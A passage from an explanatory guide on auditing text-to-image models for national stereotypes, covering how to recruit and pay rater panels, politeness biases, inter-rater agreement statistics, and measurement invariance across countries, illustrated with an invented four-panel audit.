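The standard deviation of 0.6 and the correlation of 0.2 are assumptions, and the correlation could easily be too low. If it were 0.62, as it was between pictures from the same prompt in Dai and colleagues' very different test, the smallest difference the audit could detect would be about 0.87, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. An auditor should estimate both numbers in a small pilot before paying people to rate all 360 pictures.

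## Collecting ratings from people

A picture's rating depends on who looks at it and what the auditor asks. In *Back to the Communities*, Ugandans called 60% of the pictures of Uganda demeaning, while Nigerians called 3% of the pictures of Nigeria demeaning. Swiss raters found a stereotype in every picture of Switzerland but called none demeaning. These differences come partly from the pictures and partly from the raters, so an auditor has to collect ratings in a way that can separate the two.

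### Why Uganda got 60% and Switzerland got zero

The researchers first tried to write a checklist of cultural elements, such as clothing, gestures and festivals, for scoring pictures of any country. In spring 2025 they discussed the list with 34 people in online workshops. Participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test, and one argued that only the communities could tell whether a system was working. The researchers dropped the checklist and had people judge pictures of their own countries.

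A team member from each of eight countries gave Google's Gemini 13 prompts, including ones for a person, a breakfast, a school and a birthday party. With three pictures per prompt, this made 39 pictures per country and 312 in total. The raters first wrote down what they expected to see. For each picture, they then rated:

- how well it matched the prompt and real life, and whether its elements made sense together (1 to 5)
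- whether it contained stereotypes, and whether it had demeaning connotations (yes or no)
- how satisfied they were and how it made them feel (1 to 5)

Sixteen other people, about two per country, rated the same pictures and discussed them in workshops. Across the eight countries, raters saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and demeaning connotations in about half of those.

The Ugandan and Swiss raters both thought about tourism. One Ugandan objected to a grass-thatched hut "in 2025", and another feared the pictures would put visitors off and hurt the economy. The Swiss thought their clichés attracted visitors, and felt their country had some control over its image. Both groups were partly judging how a picture might affect their country, which a count of huts or cows can't measure.

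The Nigerian raters said that none of the breakfasts met their expectations, so the Nigerian figure of 3% does not mean that the pictures were good. The raters were two men who had left Nigeria and one woman who still lived there. For one picture of "a person in Nigeria", only the woman saw a demeaning connotation. She rated her satisfaction at 2, and the men rated theirs at 4 and 5. The researchers suggest that such demographic differences may explain the low figure, but three people are too few to separate the effects of gender, residence and personal taste.

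Other groups split in similar ways. The youngest South Korean rater found several pictures demeaning because they repeated a beauty ideal of double eyelids, while two 57-year-olds did not. Irish people living abroad reacted worse to the repeated appearance of Guinness than those living in Ireland, because it reminded them of remarks they had heard abroad. Average agreement was high in the Irish and Pakistani groups, both made up of women of similar ages. An auditor could therefore raise agreement by recruiting similar people, but this would leave out those who might object.

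Small panels are common because raters cost money. Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, used three raters for each of ten countries and call the small number their main limitation. They recruited raters from five of the countries, including Ethiopia and Pakistan, through college communities, and from the other five through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. A difference between the Ethiopian and British scores could therefore partly reflect a difference between students and Prolific users.

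### What people notice about their own country

For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups with 25 Indians in late 2023. They followed the approach of *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which found that image generators can reproduce an outsider's view of South Asia. Participants suggested prompts, and the researchers ran the most common ones through Stable Diffusion 2.1 in front of them. The researchers showed four pictures at a time and asked participants an open question about what they thought.

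The participants noticed many errors that a German or American rater would probably miss. Dancers' dress and posture suggested Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, but their headgear sat above the forehead instead of near the back of the head. The results for "Indian breakfast" showed dishes from different regions on one plate, and a vegetarian from Gujarat took offence at what looked like fried eggs. A "woman from South Bombay", one of the most expensive areas in India, looked like a poor villager. The prompt "Indian women in suits" produced only sarees.

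Ghosh and colleagues call two of these problems exoticism and cultural misappropriation. Exoticism means exaggerating particular features of a culture, often making the depiction less accurate. Cultural misappropriation means putting details from one culture or subculture where they do not belong. Warmth and competence scales would not measure either problem.

The groups also show why "an Indian panel" is a vague description. Participants from the south and east found that the images of festivals and weddings mostly looked northern. A panel recruited only in Delhi might have found little wrong with the weddings. Ghosh and colleagues had mixed regions within each group to avoid shallow conversations among like-minded people.

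However, raters from the depicted group have their own prejudices and ideals. Lan, An and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Far East*, asked 20 Chinese, nine Korean and seven Japanese participants to make pictures of "an attractive East Asian woman" with DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3. The participants wrote their own prompts and found 43.7% of the 675 resulting pictures satisfactory. Nobody got a satisfactory picture on the first attempt. In interviews, they described 18 kinds of bias, which the researchers sorted into four patterns.

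| Pattern | Reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernisation | 144 | Heavy make-up, sharp cheekbones, a big smile |
| Sexualisation and feminisation | 64 | Revealing clothes, flawless skin, only young women |
| Overused or misused cultural symbols | 63 | A mother wearing a kimono in a park, a Chinese dress on a Japanese woman |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes |

An auditor who started from a list of known stereotypes would probably have looked for slanted eyes and missed the most common complaint. The reports of big smiles (14 of the 144) also matter for a warmth scale. A broad smile may look friendly to an American, but one Chinese participant found it exaggerated and typical of an American-born Chinese person.

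Some of the other complaints are less clearly about bias in the model. Participants objected to tanned skin and to faces that looked Southeast Asian, which may reflect their own ideals of beauty. Those ideals mattered because the task asked for an attractive woman, so a picture of an ordinary one could count as a failure. The interviewers also asked participants directly whether they perceived any biases, which probably led participants to find more.

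People from a country are the best judges of whether a picture of it is accurate or insulting. People from elsewhere know less about the country, so the picture is more likely to shape their beliefs about it. An audit of stereotypes needs ratings from both groups, reported separately.

### The label, the question and the number of pictures

#### Showing or hiding the nationality

The raters in all three of these studies knew which country or region the prompt named. They needed to know it to notice errors such as a Chinese dress on a woman who was meant to be Japanese. For ratings of warmth and competence, though, hiding the country is safer, so that raters judge the picture rather than the nationality.

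It is still unclear how much a nationality label changes people's ratings of generated pictures. An auditor can measure this by randomly splitting a panel in half and showing both halves the same pictures, with the label for only one half. Giving some pictures a false label would also show how raters respond to the country's name alone, but the auditor would have to tell the raters about the deception afterwards.

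#### The rater's own view or other people's

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found generated pictures and how harmful they thought others would find them. The raters came from 30 groups defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. On average, they expected others to find the pictures more harmful than they did themselves.

Differences between groups were smaller when people rated harm to others than when they rated harm to themselves. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 57% for personal harm and 53% for harm to others, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the figures were 55% and 52%. The differences may be smaller because everyone is trying to guess the same public opinion. A question about other people therefore suits an audit of widely shared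 stereotypes, but it can hide which group a picture offends.

#### One picture or a set

People can see sameness across pictures only when they view several together. A saree in one picture is unremarkable, but Ghosh and colleagues' participants objected because every woman in the four pictures of middle-class families wore one, while many of the men wore Western clothes.

Rating pictures as a set is less useful for warmth and competence, because one striking picture may determine the rating and the auditor can't tell which. It also produces fewer scores, since 40 pictures make only ten sets of four. It makes sense to have people rate single pictures first, then show them a set and ask how varied the people look.

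### Ratings that are kinder than opinions

People may say that a low-status group is warm just to be polite, without believing it. One example is the stereotype of elderly and disabled people as warm but not very competent, which psychologists call paternalistic. People who call a group incompetent probably mean it, because saying so is rude.

Psychologists in France tested this in experiments published in 2025. In one, 160 people first reported how much they avoided prejudice because of what others might think. A week later, they took a reaction-time test and then rated elderly and disabled people from 1 to 7. The researchers falsely told some of them that the test worked as a lie detector.

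| Rating | Ordinary instructions | Believed in a lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, from people who cared a lot about what others think | 5.69 | 3.94 |
| Warmth, from people who cared less | 5.05 | 4.38 |
| Competence, from everyone | 4.32 | 3.93 |

A later experiment with 247 students replaced the lie detector with survey results. Some students read that most people value honest opinions, and others read that most people think it is important not to discriminate. Among students who cared a lot about what others think, warmth ratings were 2.95 out of 5 after the honesty message and 3.88 after the discrimination message. Among the other students, the ratings were 3.72 and 3.91, which was not a clear difference.

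This is a serious problem for comparing countries. Raters seem to be most polite about groups they see as warm and incapable, so the extra warmth would not cancel out. A model that makes Ethiopians look poor might therefore get high warmth scores for them. Competence ratings changed less in these experiments, so differences in competence are easier to trust. However, the participants rated named groups, and people may be less guarded about a picture of one unnamed person.

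Each available remedy has a limit:

| Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|
| Collect ratings anonymously online | Raters may still want to think well of themselves |
| Hide the nationality | Clothes, skin colour or a street sign may reveal it |
| Ask what most people would think | The answers measure the raters' idea of public opinion |
| Tell raters that honesty is welcome | They may become harsher than they really feel because they think the auditor wants it |
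| Use a fake lie detector | It has the same problem and also requires deception |
| Ask raters why they avoid prejudice | This identifies doubtful warmth ratings but not what the raters really think |
| Add a reaction-time test such as the Implicit Association Test | It scores the rater, not the picture |

Anonymous ratings of unlabelled pictures and a short questionnaire on the raters' motives are enough to start most audits. If only the raters who worry about others' opinions give high warmth scores to people who look poor, the auditor should not rely on those scores.

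People who rate their own group may hold back too. *Implicit Belittlements Call for Implicit Measures* proposes that targets of a paternalistic stereotype notice its insulting side but do not or cannot always report it, while they easily report enjoying its flattering side. One reason is that people who blame prejudice for a bad experience can come across as complainers. The Irish group in *Back to the Communities* laughed at the pictures of people gazing at pints of Guinness. They may have been hiding annoyance, or may just have found the pictures funny. A comment box next to each scale would help an auditor tell which.

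### Paying and protecting raters

Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a session that lasted 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. Bayramli and colleagues paid each rater about $21 or $22, depending on how they recruited them. Low pay encourages rushing, which adds noise to the ratings, and it is especially hard to justify when raters must look at insults to their own country.

Raters should also be able to skip pictures. Rastogi and colleagues' interface showed only the prompt until the rater chose to view the picture or skip it. An audit that hides the nationality can't show the prompt, but it can give a general warning and a skip button. The auditor should count skips for each country and panel, because the people a picture offends most may skip it, which would make the remaining ratings look too favourable.

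Bayramli and colleagues checked all the pictures themselves before showing them to 30 raters, none of whom reported a disturbing one. This screening works for pictures of food and buildings, but in an audit of stereotypes, excluding the most disturbing pictures would leave out part of what the audit is meant to measure.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement among raters as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and as signal when it comes from the raters' beliefs and experience.

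Averaging ratings cancels random errors, as when one person clicks 4 instead of 3 and another clicks 2 instead of 3, but it works badly when people see a picture from different standpoints. Gemini drew "a person in Switzerland" in what looked like Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss raters gave the picture 5 and 4 for coherence, while a German-speaking Swiss rater recognised the mistake and gave it 1. The average is 3.3, close to "somewhat" coherent, a rating none of them chose.

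Adding raters does not remove this kind of disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on a language task in which people still disagreed as researchers collected more ratings. A majority vote would be even worse than an average here, because it would discard the rating from the only person who noticed the lederhosen.

#### Agreement on yes-or-no questions

Two raters who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

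κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pictures on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 pictures is demeaning, and each says yes to 20. They both say yes to 10 and both say no to 70, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, they would both say yes to 4% and both say no to 64%, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

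Kappa can be very low when almost every answer is the same. If two people each call two of 39 pictures demeaning, with no overlap, they agree on 90% of the pictures and kappa is about −0.05.

*Back to the Communities* reports Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but allows more than two raters. This is a different statistic from the alpha used earlier for questionnaire items. On the question about demeaning connotations, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00 for Nigeria, where there were too few yes answers to show much agreement. It was 1.00 for Switzerland, but that value is not very informative because everyone answered no every time, which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

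The Ugandan result, 0.09, is the most informative. The raters often called pictures demeaning but hardly agreed on which ones. The 60% is therefore good evidence that Ugandans found many of the pictures demeaning, but it does not identify which ones are.

#### Agreement on scales

For ratings from 1 to 5, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). When different people rate different pictures, its simplest form is:

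ICC = variance between pictures / (variance between pictures + variance between raters of the same picture)

An ICC of 0.25 means that a quarter of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between the pictures and the rest from differences between raters. To estimate it from k ratings per picture, an auditor uses two quantities from an analysis of variance:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

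W is the variance among the ratings of each picture, averaged across pictures, and B is k times the variance of the pictures' average ratings. Subtracting W removes the part of B that comes from the raters.

Neither kappa nor the ICC shows whether low agreement comes from noise or from differences in the raters' standpoints. Overall reliability was only 0.24 in the study by Rastogi and colleagues, partly because they deliberately chose pictures that had divided earlier raters. To look for shared standpoints, they divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed with each other clearly more than with outsiders. It was 0.83 for East Asian raters aged 44 and over, which gives no sign of a shared view. Auditors therefore have to check whether people in a demographic group share a standpoint.

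*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that tries to reduce raters' errors while keeping real differences between groups. *Just a strange pic* (2025) treats raters' disagreements about the safety of generated pictures as evidence of their social experience. Asking raters for written reasons, such as "those are Bavarian trousers", is a simpler and faster way to tell errors from real differences than using a statistical model.

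### The invented audit: four panels

The invented audit now has its 360 pictures, and the auditor recruits four panels of 60 people to rate them.

| Part of the invented audit | Choice |
|---|---|
| Panels | Germany, India, Nigeria and the United States |
| Pictures per person | 36 in random order, four for each country and four unmarked |
| Nationality | Hidden; at the end, raters guess the country for a few pictures |
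| Open question | Before seeing any scale, each person describes nine of the pictures |
| Scales | Warmth (warm, sincere) and competence (competent, confident), from 1 to 5 |
| Wording | "How competent does this person look?" |
| Other options | Skip a picture; add a comment |

Everyone sees the same number of pictures for each country, so a harsh rater lowers all the countries' scores about equally. Each person gives 144 ratings, fewer than the 598 in the first Stereotype Content Model study.

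Each panel gives 60 × 36 = 2,160 ratings on each scale, or six per picture. Suppose the ICC for competence is 0.25 in every panel, so a single rating is a poor guide to a picture. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for repeated pictures, also gives the reliability of an average of six raters:

reliability = 6 × 0.25 / (1 + 5 × 0.25) = 0.67

This fits the audit's earlier assumption that picture averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, or a variance of 0.36. Two-thirds of that variance, 0.24, comes from the pictures, and the other 0.12 comes from the raters. With one rating per picture, the raters' part would be six times as large, 0.72, and the pictures' share of the variance would be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.72), which is again 0.25.

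#### Should the auditor pool the panels?

The formula predicts a reliability of 0.89 if all 24 ratings of each picture are pooled. It assumes that every extra rating measures the same thing, which is true only if the panels are interchangeable, meaning that a German's rating differs from a Nigerian's no more than from another German's.

Suppose a picture shows a Nigerian man in traditional dress at a bus stop. The average competence ratings are 4.1 from the Nigerian panel, 3.7 from the Indian panel and 2.7 from both the German and American panels. The pooled average is 3.3, which describes none of the panels. It also depends on whom the auditor recruited, since with only the German and American panels it would be 2.7. Recruiting more raters from the same four countries would make the pooled average more stable but wouldn't fix either problem.

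The auditor can check for this by correlating two panels' average ratings across pictures. If the panels are interchangeable, the correlation should be about 0.67, the reliability of each panel's averages, because noise keeps it below 1. If it is only 0.40, the estimated correlation without noise is 0.40 / 0.67, or about 0.60. The panels would partly agree, but pooling their ratings would hide real differences between them.

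Pooling the four panels would add little precision in any case. With 24 ratings per picture, the smallest difference between countries that the audit can reliably detect would fall only from 0.58 to 0.55, before correcting for multiple comparisons. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only five scenes and 40 pictures per country. The auditor should therefore report the panels separately.

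Even a high correlation would not show that a rating of 3 means the same to a German as to a Nigerian. That depends on measurement invariance, which an auditor has to test before comparing the panels' scores directly.

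## Comparing ratings across countries

Panels in two countries may give the same picture different warmth scores because they see the person differently, or because they understand the word "warm" or use the 1-to-5 scale differently. An auditor comparing national stereotypes has to separate these two causes.

Stereotypes of a nationality also vary with who holds them. *Stereotype content model across cultures* (Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues, 2009) quotes an Italian who moved to Germany in the 1950s: "Germans love Italians, but don't admire them. Italians admire Germans, but don't love them." The invented audit has panels in Germany, India, Nigeria and the United States, so it measures how pictures of Ethiopians look to people in those four countries, not to Kenyans or to Ethiopians themselves.

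### Warmth and competence outside the United States

Fiske and colleagues developed the Stereotype Content Model (SCM) with American participants. Cuddy and colleagues tested it with 1,028 people in seven European and three East Asian samples. In general, warmth and competence again separated the groups, and many groups scored high on one and low on the other. Participants in every sample saw high-status groups as competent, but they saw competitive groups as cold much less consistently.

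| Sample | Correlation of status with competence | Correlation of competition with warmth |
|---|---|---|
| United States (earlier study) | .88 | −.31 |
| Belgium | .72 | −.48 |
| France | .63 | −.02 |
| Germany | .68 | −.15 |
| Netherlands | .84 | −.05 |
| Portugal | .85 | −.17 |
| Spain | .87 | −.15 |
| United Kingdom | .85 | −.04 |
| Hong Kong | .87 | −.15 |
| Japan | .75 | −.17 |
| South Korea | .64 | −.39 |

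In the French, Dutch and British samples, the correlations between competition and warmth were too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between status and competence, which matters more for pictures, was strong in every sample.

Americans and Europeans rated their own groups, and mainstream groups such as the middle class, among the warmest and most competent. The East Asian participants did not, although they rated some other groups poorly. They may have seen their own groups less favourably, or thought it rude to praise them. Either way, if South Koreans rate pictures of South Koreans lower than Americans rate pictures of Americans, the image model is not necessarily the cause.

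The SCM also works for ethnic groups within one country. In *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia*, Grigoryev, Fiske and Batkhina (2019) had 438 people rate Russia's 60 largest ethnic groups, and the groups again fell into four clusters. In a joint study by supporters of the SCM and of the rival ABC model, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues found that 2,356 people from four continents agreed less about which groups are warm than about which are competent.

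### Inequality, conflict and mixed stereotypes

Durante, Fiske and colleagues (2013), in *Nations' income inequality predicts ambivalence in stereotype content*, examined whether some societies have more mixed stereotypes than others. About 1,379 people first listed the groups in their society. They named 235 groups, 140 of them in only one of the surveys. Then 3,229 people, mostly students, rated the groups on their own country's list. They made up 37 samples from 25 countries and territories.

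In 20 of the 37 samples, most groups had mixed stereotypes. To measure this more precisely, Durante and colleagues correlated warmth with competence across the groups in each sample. A high positive correlation means people see most groups as either both warm and competent or neither. A correlation near zero means people see many groups as warm but incompetent, or competent but cold.

More unequal countries had lower correlations and therefore more mixed stereotypes. Durante and colleagues suggest that mixed stereotypes help people accept inequality, because a poor group at least gets credit for being friendly. The relationship is modest, at −.34 in KNOMAD's *Stereotyping Immigrants Inequality & Conflict* (2017), so inequality accounts for about 12% of the variation between samples. The 37 samples are not fully independent, because Switzerland and Bolivia supplied four each and each country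 has only one national inequality figure.

Two samples, Israeli Arabs and people in Northern Ireland, fitted the pattern badly, which made the researchers wonder whether conflict played a role, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *War and Peace and Stereotypes*. Durante, Fiske and colleagues followed this up in *Ambivalent stereotypes link to peace, conflict, and inequality across 38 nations* (2017), with 4,344 people in 49 samples. Stereotypes were more mixed in countries with intermediate levels of conflict, such as the United States, than in very peaceful countries, such as Denmark, or countries with severe conflict, such as Pakistan. The study also replicated the link with inequality.

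These results are correlations across countries at one point in time. Princeton University's *Friend or foe?* (2017) reports that the researchers caution that these broad conclusions may not describe every stereotype within a country, and that surveys following countries over time would be better evidence. Experiments have had mixed results. *Lay representations of social class* cites one in which people judged high earners more competent when inequality was high, and another in which high inequality made both rich and poor people seem less competent.

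Economic inequality in the country being judged may also affect ratings. In *Impact of economic inequality on national stereotypes and dehumanization*, Álamo-Hernández, Betancor-Rodríguez and Rodríguez-Pérez (2024) asked 245 people in Spain about countries with high and low inequality. The participants saw people from the more equal countries as more competent and moral, but less sociable.

This result exposes a weakness in the invented audit. Its warmth scale averages "warm", which measures sociability, and "sincere", which measures morality. If one country's pictures score half a point higher than another's on "warm" and half a point lower on "sincere", the two countries will get the same warmth score. The auditor should therefore also report the two items separately.

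### Shared beliefs and true ones

If all four panels rated the generated Germans as competent but cold, this would be good evidence that the pictures give people in different countries a similar impression, but it would not be evidence that Germans are cold.

Terracciano and colleagues showed that shared beliefs about national character can be inaccurate in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (2005). They asked 3,989 people to describe the typical member of their own culture and compared these descriptions with average personality scores from people's ratings of themselves and of individuals they knew. The descriptions were reliable but did not match the personality scores.

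Answers to personality questionnaires may also be hard to compare across countries, because people may judge themselves against those around them. Someone surrounded by very punctual people may call themselves unpunctual, even if they would seem punctual in another country. This makes it harder to prove that national stereotypes are false, but they are not true just because people agree on them.

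Other beliefs about countries are partly accurate. In *Perceptions of national wealth and skill influence pay expectations*, participants gave the highest average skill score to Western countries (4.13), which also had the most schooling (17.25 years). But they rated Gulf Arab countries and other Arab countries almost the same (2.90 and 2.87), although average schooling was 15 years in the Gulf countries and 11.25 in the others.

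Comparing ratings of pictures with ratings of country names tests only whether the pictures match a shared belief, so checking whether that belief is accurate requires separate evidence about the people in those countries.

### Three levels of invariance

Measurement invariance means that an instrument works the same way in different populations. To test it, researchers usually assume that each answer depends on an impression that they can't observe directly:

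x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a rater's answer to one item, such as "sincere", and η is how warm the rater finds the person. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one point. The intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer, including carelessness.

Researchers then test increasingly strict assumptions, stopping when the model no longer fits the answers well enough.

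1. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same scales in each country. This would fail if "confident" went with "competent" in Germany but mainly suggested arrogance in India. The auditor could not compare the scales at all.
2. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If λ for "sincere" is 0.8 in Germany and 0.4 in India, a one-point difference in how warm two people seem raises the answer by 0.8 points in Germany but only 0.4 in India. With equal loadings, an auditor can compare correlations and differences between pictures.
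3. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Suppose λ is 0.8 in both countries, but τ is 1.0 in Germany and 1.5 in India. Raters whose impression of a person is 3 will then answer 3.4 in Germany and 3.9 in India. Average scores are comparable only if this kind of difference is absent.

A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires equal amounts of noise across countries, but researchers can compare averages without it. They often accept partial invariance, in which at least two items per scale behave the same way in every country and the others may differ.

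A scale can pass all these tests and still give misleading averages, because the scalar test only detects items that behave differently from the rest of the scale. If Indian raters answer every warmth item half a point higher out of politeness, no item stands out, and the model attributes the whole shift to a warmer impression.

### How often the scales pass

In *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) re-analysed data from 66 publications that had used the SCM. They tested whether the ratings of each group formed one warmth scale and one competence scale, and then whether these scales worked the same way for different groups in the same data set.

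| | English-language data | German-language data |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 78 | 29 |
| Participants | 20,819 | 10,854 |
| Ratings of a group that fitted the two scales | 204 of 586 (35%) | 178 of 507 (35%) |
| Data sets with at least partial metric invariance for some groups | 26 (33%) | 16 (55%) |
| Data sets with at least partial scalar invariance for some groups | 21 (27%) | 14 (48%) |
| Data sets with full scalar invariance for every group | 3 | 2 |

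The data sets that passed often did so only after the researchers dropped some groups. Across all the data, only 11% of the rated groups reached a level at which comparing averages made sense.

The scales were nevertheless reliable, with average reliabilities above .80, because items can correlate strongly without dividing neatly into warmth and competence. One explanation, from *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* by Sayans-Jiménez, Cuadrado and colleagues (2017), is that a general liking or disliking of a group affects every answer. Someone who dislikes a group may mark it down on both "friendly" and "capable".

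The failures do not show that all those studies were wrong. The statistical model gave no usable result for 134 of the English-language ratings, and Friehs and colleagues note that many samples were small for this method and that their own earlier research has the same problems. However, their list of SCM studies that had tested scale structure or invariance does not include Cuddy and colleagues' cross-cultural study or either of Durante and colleagues'. The inequality result is therefore less certain than it looks, because it depends on comparing correlations between countries, which requires at least metric invariance.

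#### Tests across countries

Friehs and colleagues mostly compared groups rather than countries. *Comparing Social Perceptions of Culturally Emic Protagonists Using the Stereotype Content Model*, by Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues, tests comparisons between countries more directly. In eight countries, 2,901 people, mainly students, rated their head of state, physicians and the movement protesting against COVID measures. Each scale had six items and was in English, German, Portuguese or Spanish.

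Across all eight countries, warmth ratings reached at least partial scalar invariance for the head of state and the protest movement, and partial metric invariance for physicians. Competence ratings failed even the configural test for the head of state and physicians, and passed only that test for the protest movement. Across all the combinations of countries the researchers tried, 25 of 57 competence analyses failed the configural test.

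Countries that shared a language did not always produce comparable scores. Competence ratings of physicians failed the configural test between the United States and the United Kingdom, and ratings from Brazil and Portugal often failed invariance tests. Brazil and Argentina, which have different languages, reached partial strict invariance on both scales for everyone rated.

Schemmerling and colleagues conclude that competence may depend more on culture than warmth does. However, their competence scale included "influential", "assertive" and "persistent", and most of the items they had to drop came from this group. A scale of words like "capable" and "skilled" might work better.

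The study's method may also have overstated how comparable the countries are. It ranked each country's items by loading, then matched the top item in one country with the top item in another, even if the words were different. This helps test whether countries share a general idea of warmth, but not whether "honest" works the same way in English and Spanish. The study included no Asian or African country, so it offers little guidance on India or Nigeria.

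The invented audit's current questionnaire could not establish whether ratings can be compared across countries. Each scale has only two items, so if one works differently in India, too few remain to test for partial invariance. Friehs and colleagues recommend more than three items per scale. The panels of 60 people are also small compared with those in Schemmerling and colleagues' study, which had at least 273 people per country. The auditor could run a separate survey in which about 300 people in each country rate a small selection of the pictures on six items per scale.

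### One panel scores everyone half a point warmer

Suppose that the German and Indian panels in the invented audit have exactly the same impressions of the pictures, but the Indian panel gives every picture half a point more for warmth. The invented results would be:

| Pictures from prompts naming | German panel | Indian panel | Difference from unmarked, both panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 3.40 | 3.90 | – |
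| Germany | 3.20 | 3.70 | −0.20 |
| India | 3.10 | 3.60 | −0.30 |
| Nigeria | 2.70 | 3.20 | −0.70 |

An auditor who compared the raw averages would wrongly conclude that the Indian panel sees generated Nigerians as warmer than the German panel does. The mistake would be worse if each panel had rated only pictures of its own country, as the evaluators in *Back to the Communities* did. Both panels rated the generated Indians as slightly less warm than the generated Germans, but the auditor would have only the scores of 3.20 for Germany and 3.60 for India, and would conclude that the model makes Indians look warmer.

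Subtracting each panel's score for the unmarked pictures from its score for the Nigerian pictures removes the extra half point, because it is in both scores. The gap is then 0.70 points for both panels.

#### When the shift depends on the nationality

Suppose that the Indian panel also gives pictures of Indians an extra half point, perhaps because raters favour their compatriots. The score for India rises from 3.60 to 4.10, and subtracting the unmarked score gives +0.20, compared with −0.30 in the German panel. The two panels seem to disagree about whether the model makes Indians look warm or cold.

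Written as a formula, a panel's average score for one country is:

score = impression + panel shift + extra shift for that country

Subtracting the unmarked score removes the panel shift but not the extra shift. Politeness can cause the same problem. If Indian raters avoid rating people who look poor harshly, and so add half a point to the Nigerian pictures, the gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.20.

German raters may also favour the unmarked pictures if these show mostly white people, as in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, because the raters may take those people for Germans. If that adds 0.30 to the unmarked score, the German panel's gap for Nigeria grows from 0.70 to 1.00, even though the panel rates the Nigerian pictures the same. The auditor should therefore also compare each country with the average of all eight countries.

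The audit is fairly good at detecting an extra shift, because both panels rate the same pictures. In the previous section's example, differences between raters contributed 0.12 to the variance of a picture's average in each panel. If the panels otherwise differ only by this noise, the standard error of the disagreement between them about a country, relative to the unmarked pictures, is:

√(2 × (0.12 + 0.12) / 40) = 0.11

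The smallest disagreement the audit can detect with 80% power is about 0.31 points (2.80 × 0.11), before correcting for multiple comparisons.

If the Indian and German panels disagree, the Indian panel might favour Indians, or it might notice a friendly gesture that Germans miss. The test with true and false country labels from the previous section would help distinguish these explanations. If the label alone changes the rating by half a point, that change comes from the raters' view of the nationality rather than anything in the picture.

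A panel may also avoid the ends of the scale. This could make its differences half as large as another panel's, so that Nigeria's gap would be 0.35 instead of 0.70, but the order of the countries would stay the same. Dividing each panel's differences by its own standard deviation would make the numbers match, but it would also hide cases where a panel really sees less difference between the countries.

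### Groups within a country

A national average can hide large differences within a country. In *Spontaneous stereotypes*, Caldera and Mosso (2026) asked 245 young Italians how people in their society see southern Italians compared with northerners. On scales from 1 to 5, southerners scored 4.45 for sociability, but 2.87 for assertiveness, 2.72 for morality and 2.16 for ability.

Much of this would not be visible on the SCM's two scales, warmth and competence. Averaging sociability and morality gives a warmth score of about 3.6, which describes neither. A model with four separate scales fitted the answers well, but a model with only the SCM's two fitted badly.

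Participants also typed words that people commonly use about southerners. Words about high sociability were the most common, but the first word a participant typed was more often about low ability (86 times against 54). The most frequent negative word was a slur for southerners, followed by "ignorant" and "mafia". Participants from the south reported broadly the same stereotype but rated their group as more moral than northerners did.

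An Italian panel recruited in Milan might therefore give different morality ratings from one recruited in Naples. The difference in this study was small, and participants were recruited through personal contacts rather than random sampling. Still, an auditor should record raters' regions, and could add prompts such as "a person from Naples" to check whether a model depicts Italians differently by region.

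Language models also have regional stereotypes, which may affect pictures when a language model revises the prompt. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six models rate people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits. For ambition, two models' ratings of different regions differed by as much as 3 points on a five-point scale. Regions with larger economies got higher competence scores (an average correlation of .81) and slightly lower warmth scores (−.33). The study did not test whether these differences carry over to pictures. If they do, an auditor who asks only for "a person from China" would miss them.

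Di and colleagues also found a real shift similar to the one in the invented panel. When they switched from Chinese to English prompts, GLM-5.2's average ratings fell by 0.47 for warmth and 0.74 for competence. But the order of the regions stayed similar, with correlations of .75 and .83 between the two languages. Someone who compared the raw averages would think the English prompts produced a more negative stereotype of Chinese people, although they mostly just lowered the numbers.

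### The language of the prompt

Writing German prompts for the German panel and Hindi prompts for the Indian one is closer to how people use the systems. But the panels would then rate different pictures, and the prompt language itself can change who appears in them.

*SoS*, short for "Surface-over-Semantics", measured this effect in seven open image models. Its researchers asked for people from 171 national and cultural groups in 14 languages. They wanted to know whether a picture looks more like the group that the prompt names or like a typical picture for the prompt's language. For each picture, they calculated:

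SoS = similarity to the named group − similarity to the prompt's language

The first similarity is between the picture and the average of all pictures of the same group, across all languages. The second is between the picture and the average of all pictures from prompts in the same language, whatever group they name. If a Finnish prompt asks for a Nigerian and the similarities are 0.62 and 0.67, the score is 0.62 − 0.67 = −0.05, so the picture is closer to the average Finnish-prompt picture than to the average picture of a Nigerian.

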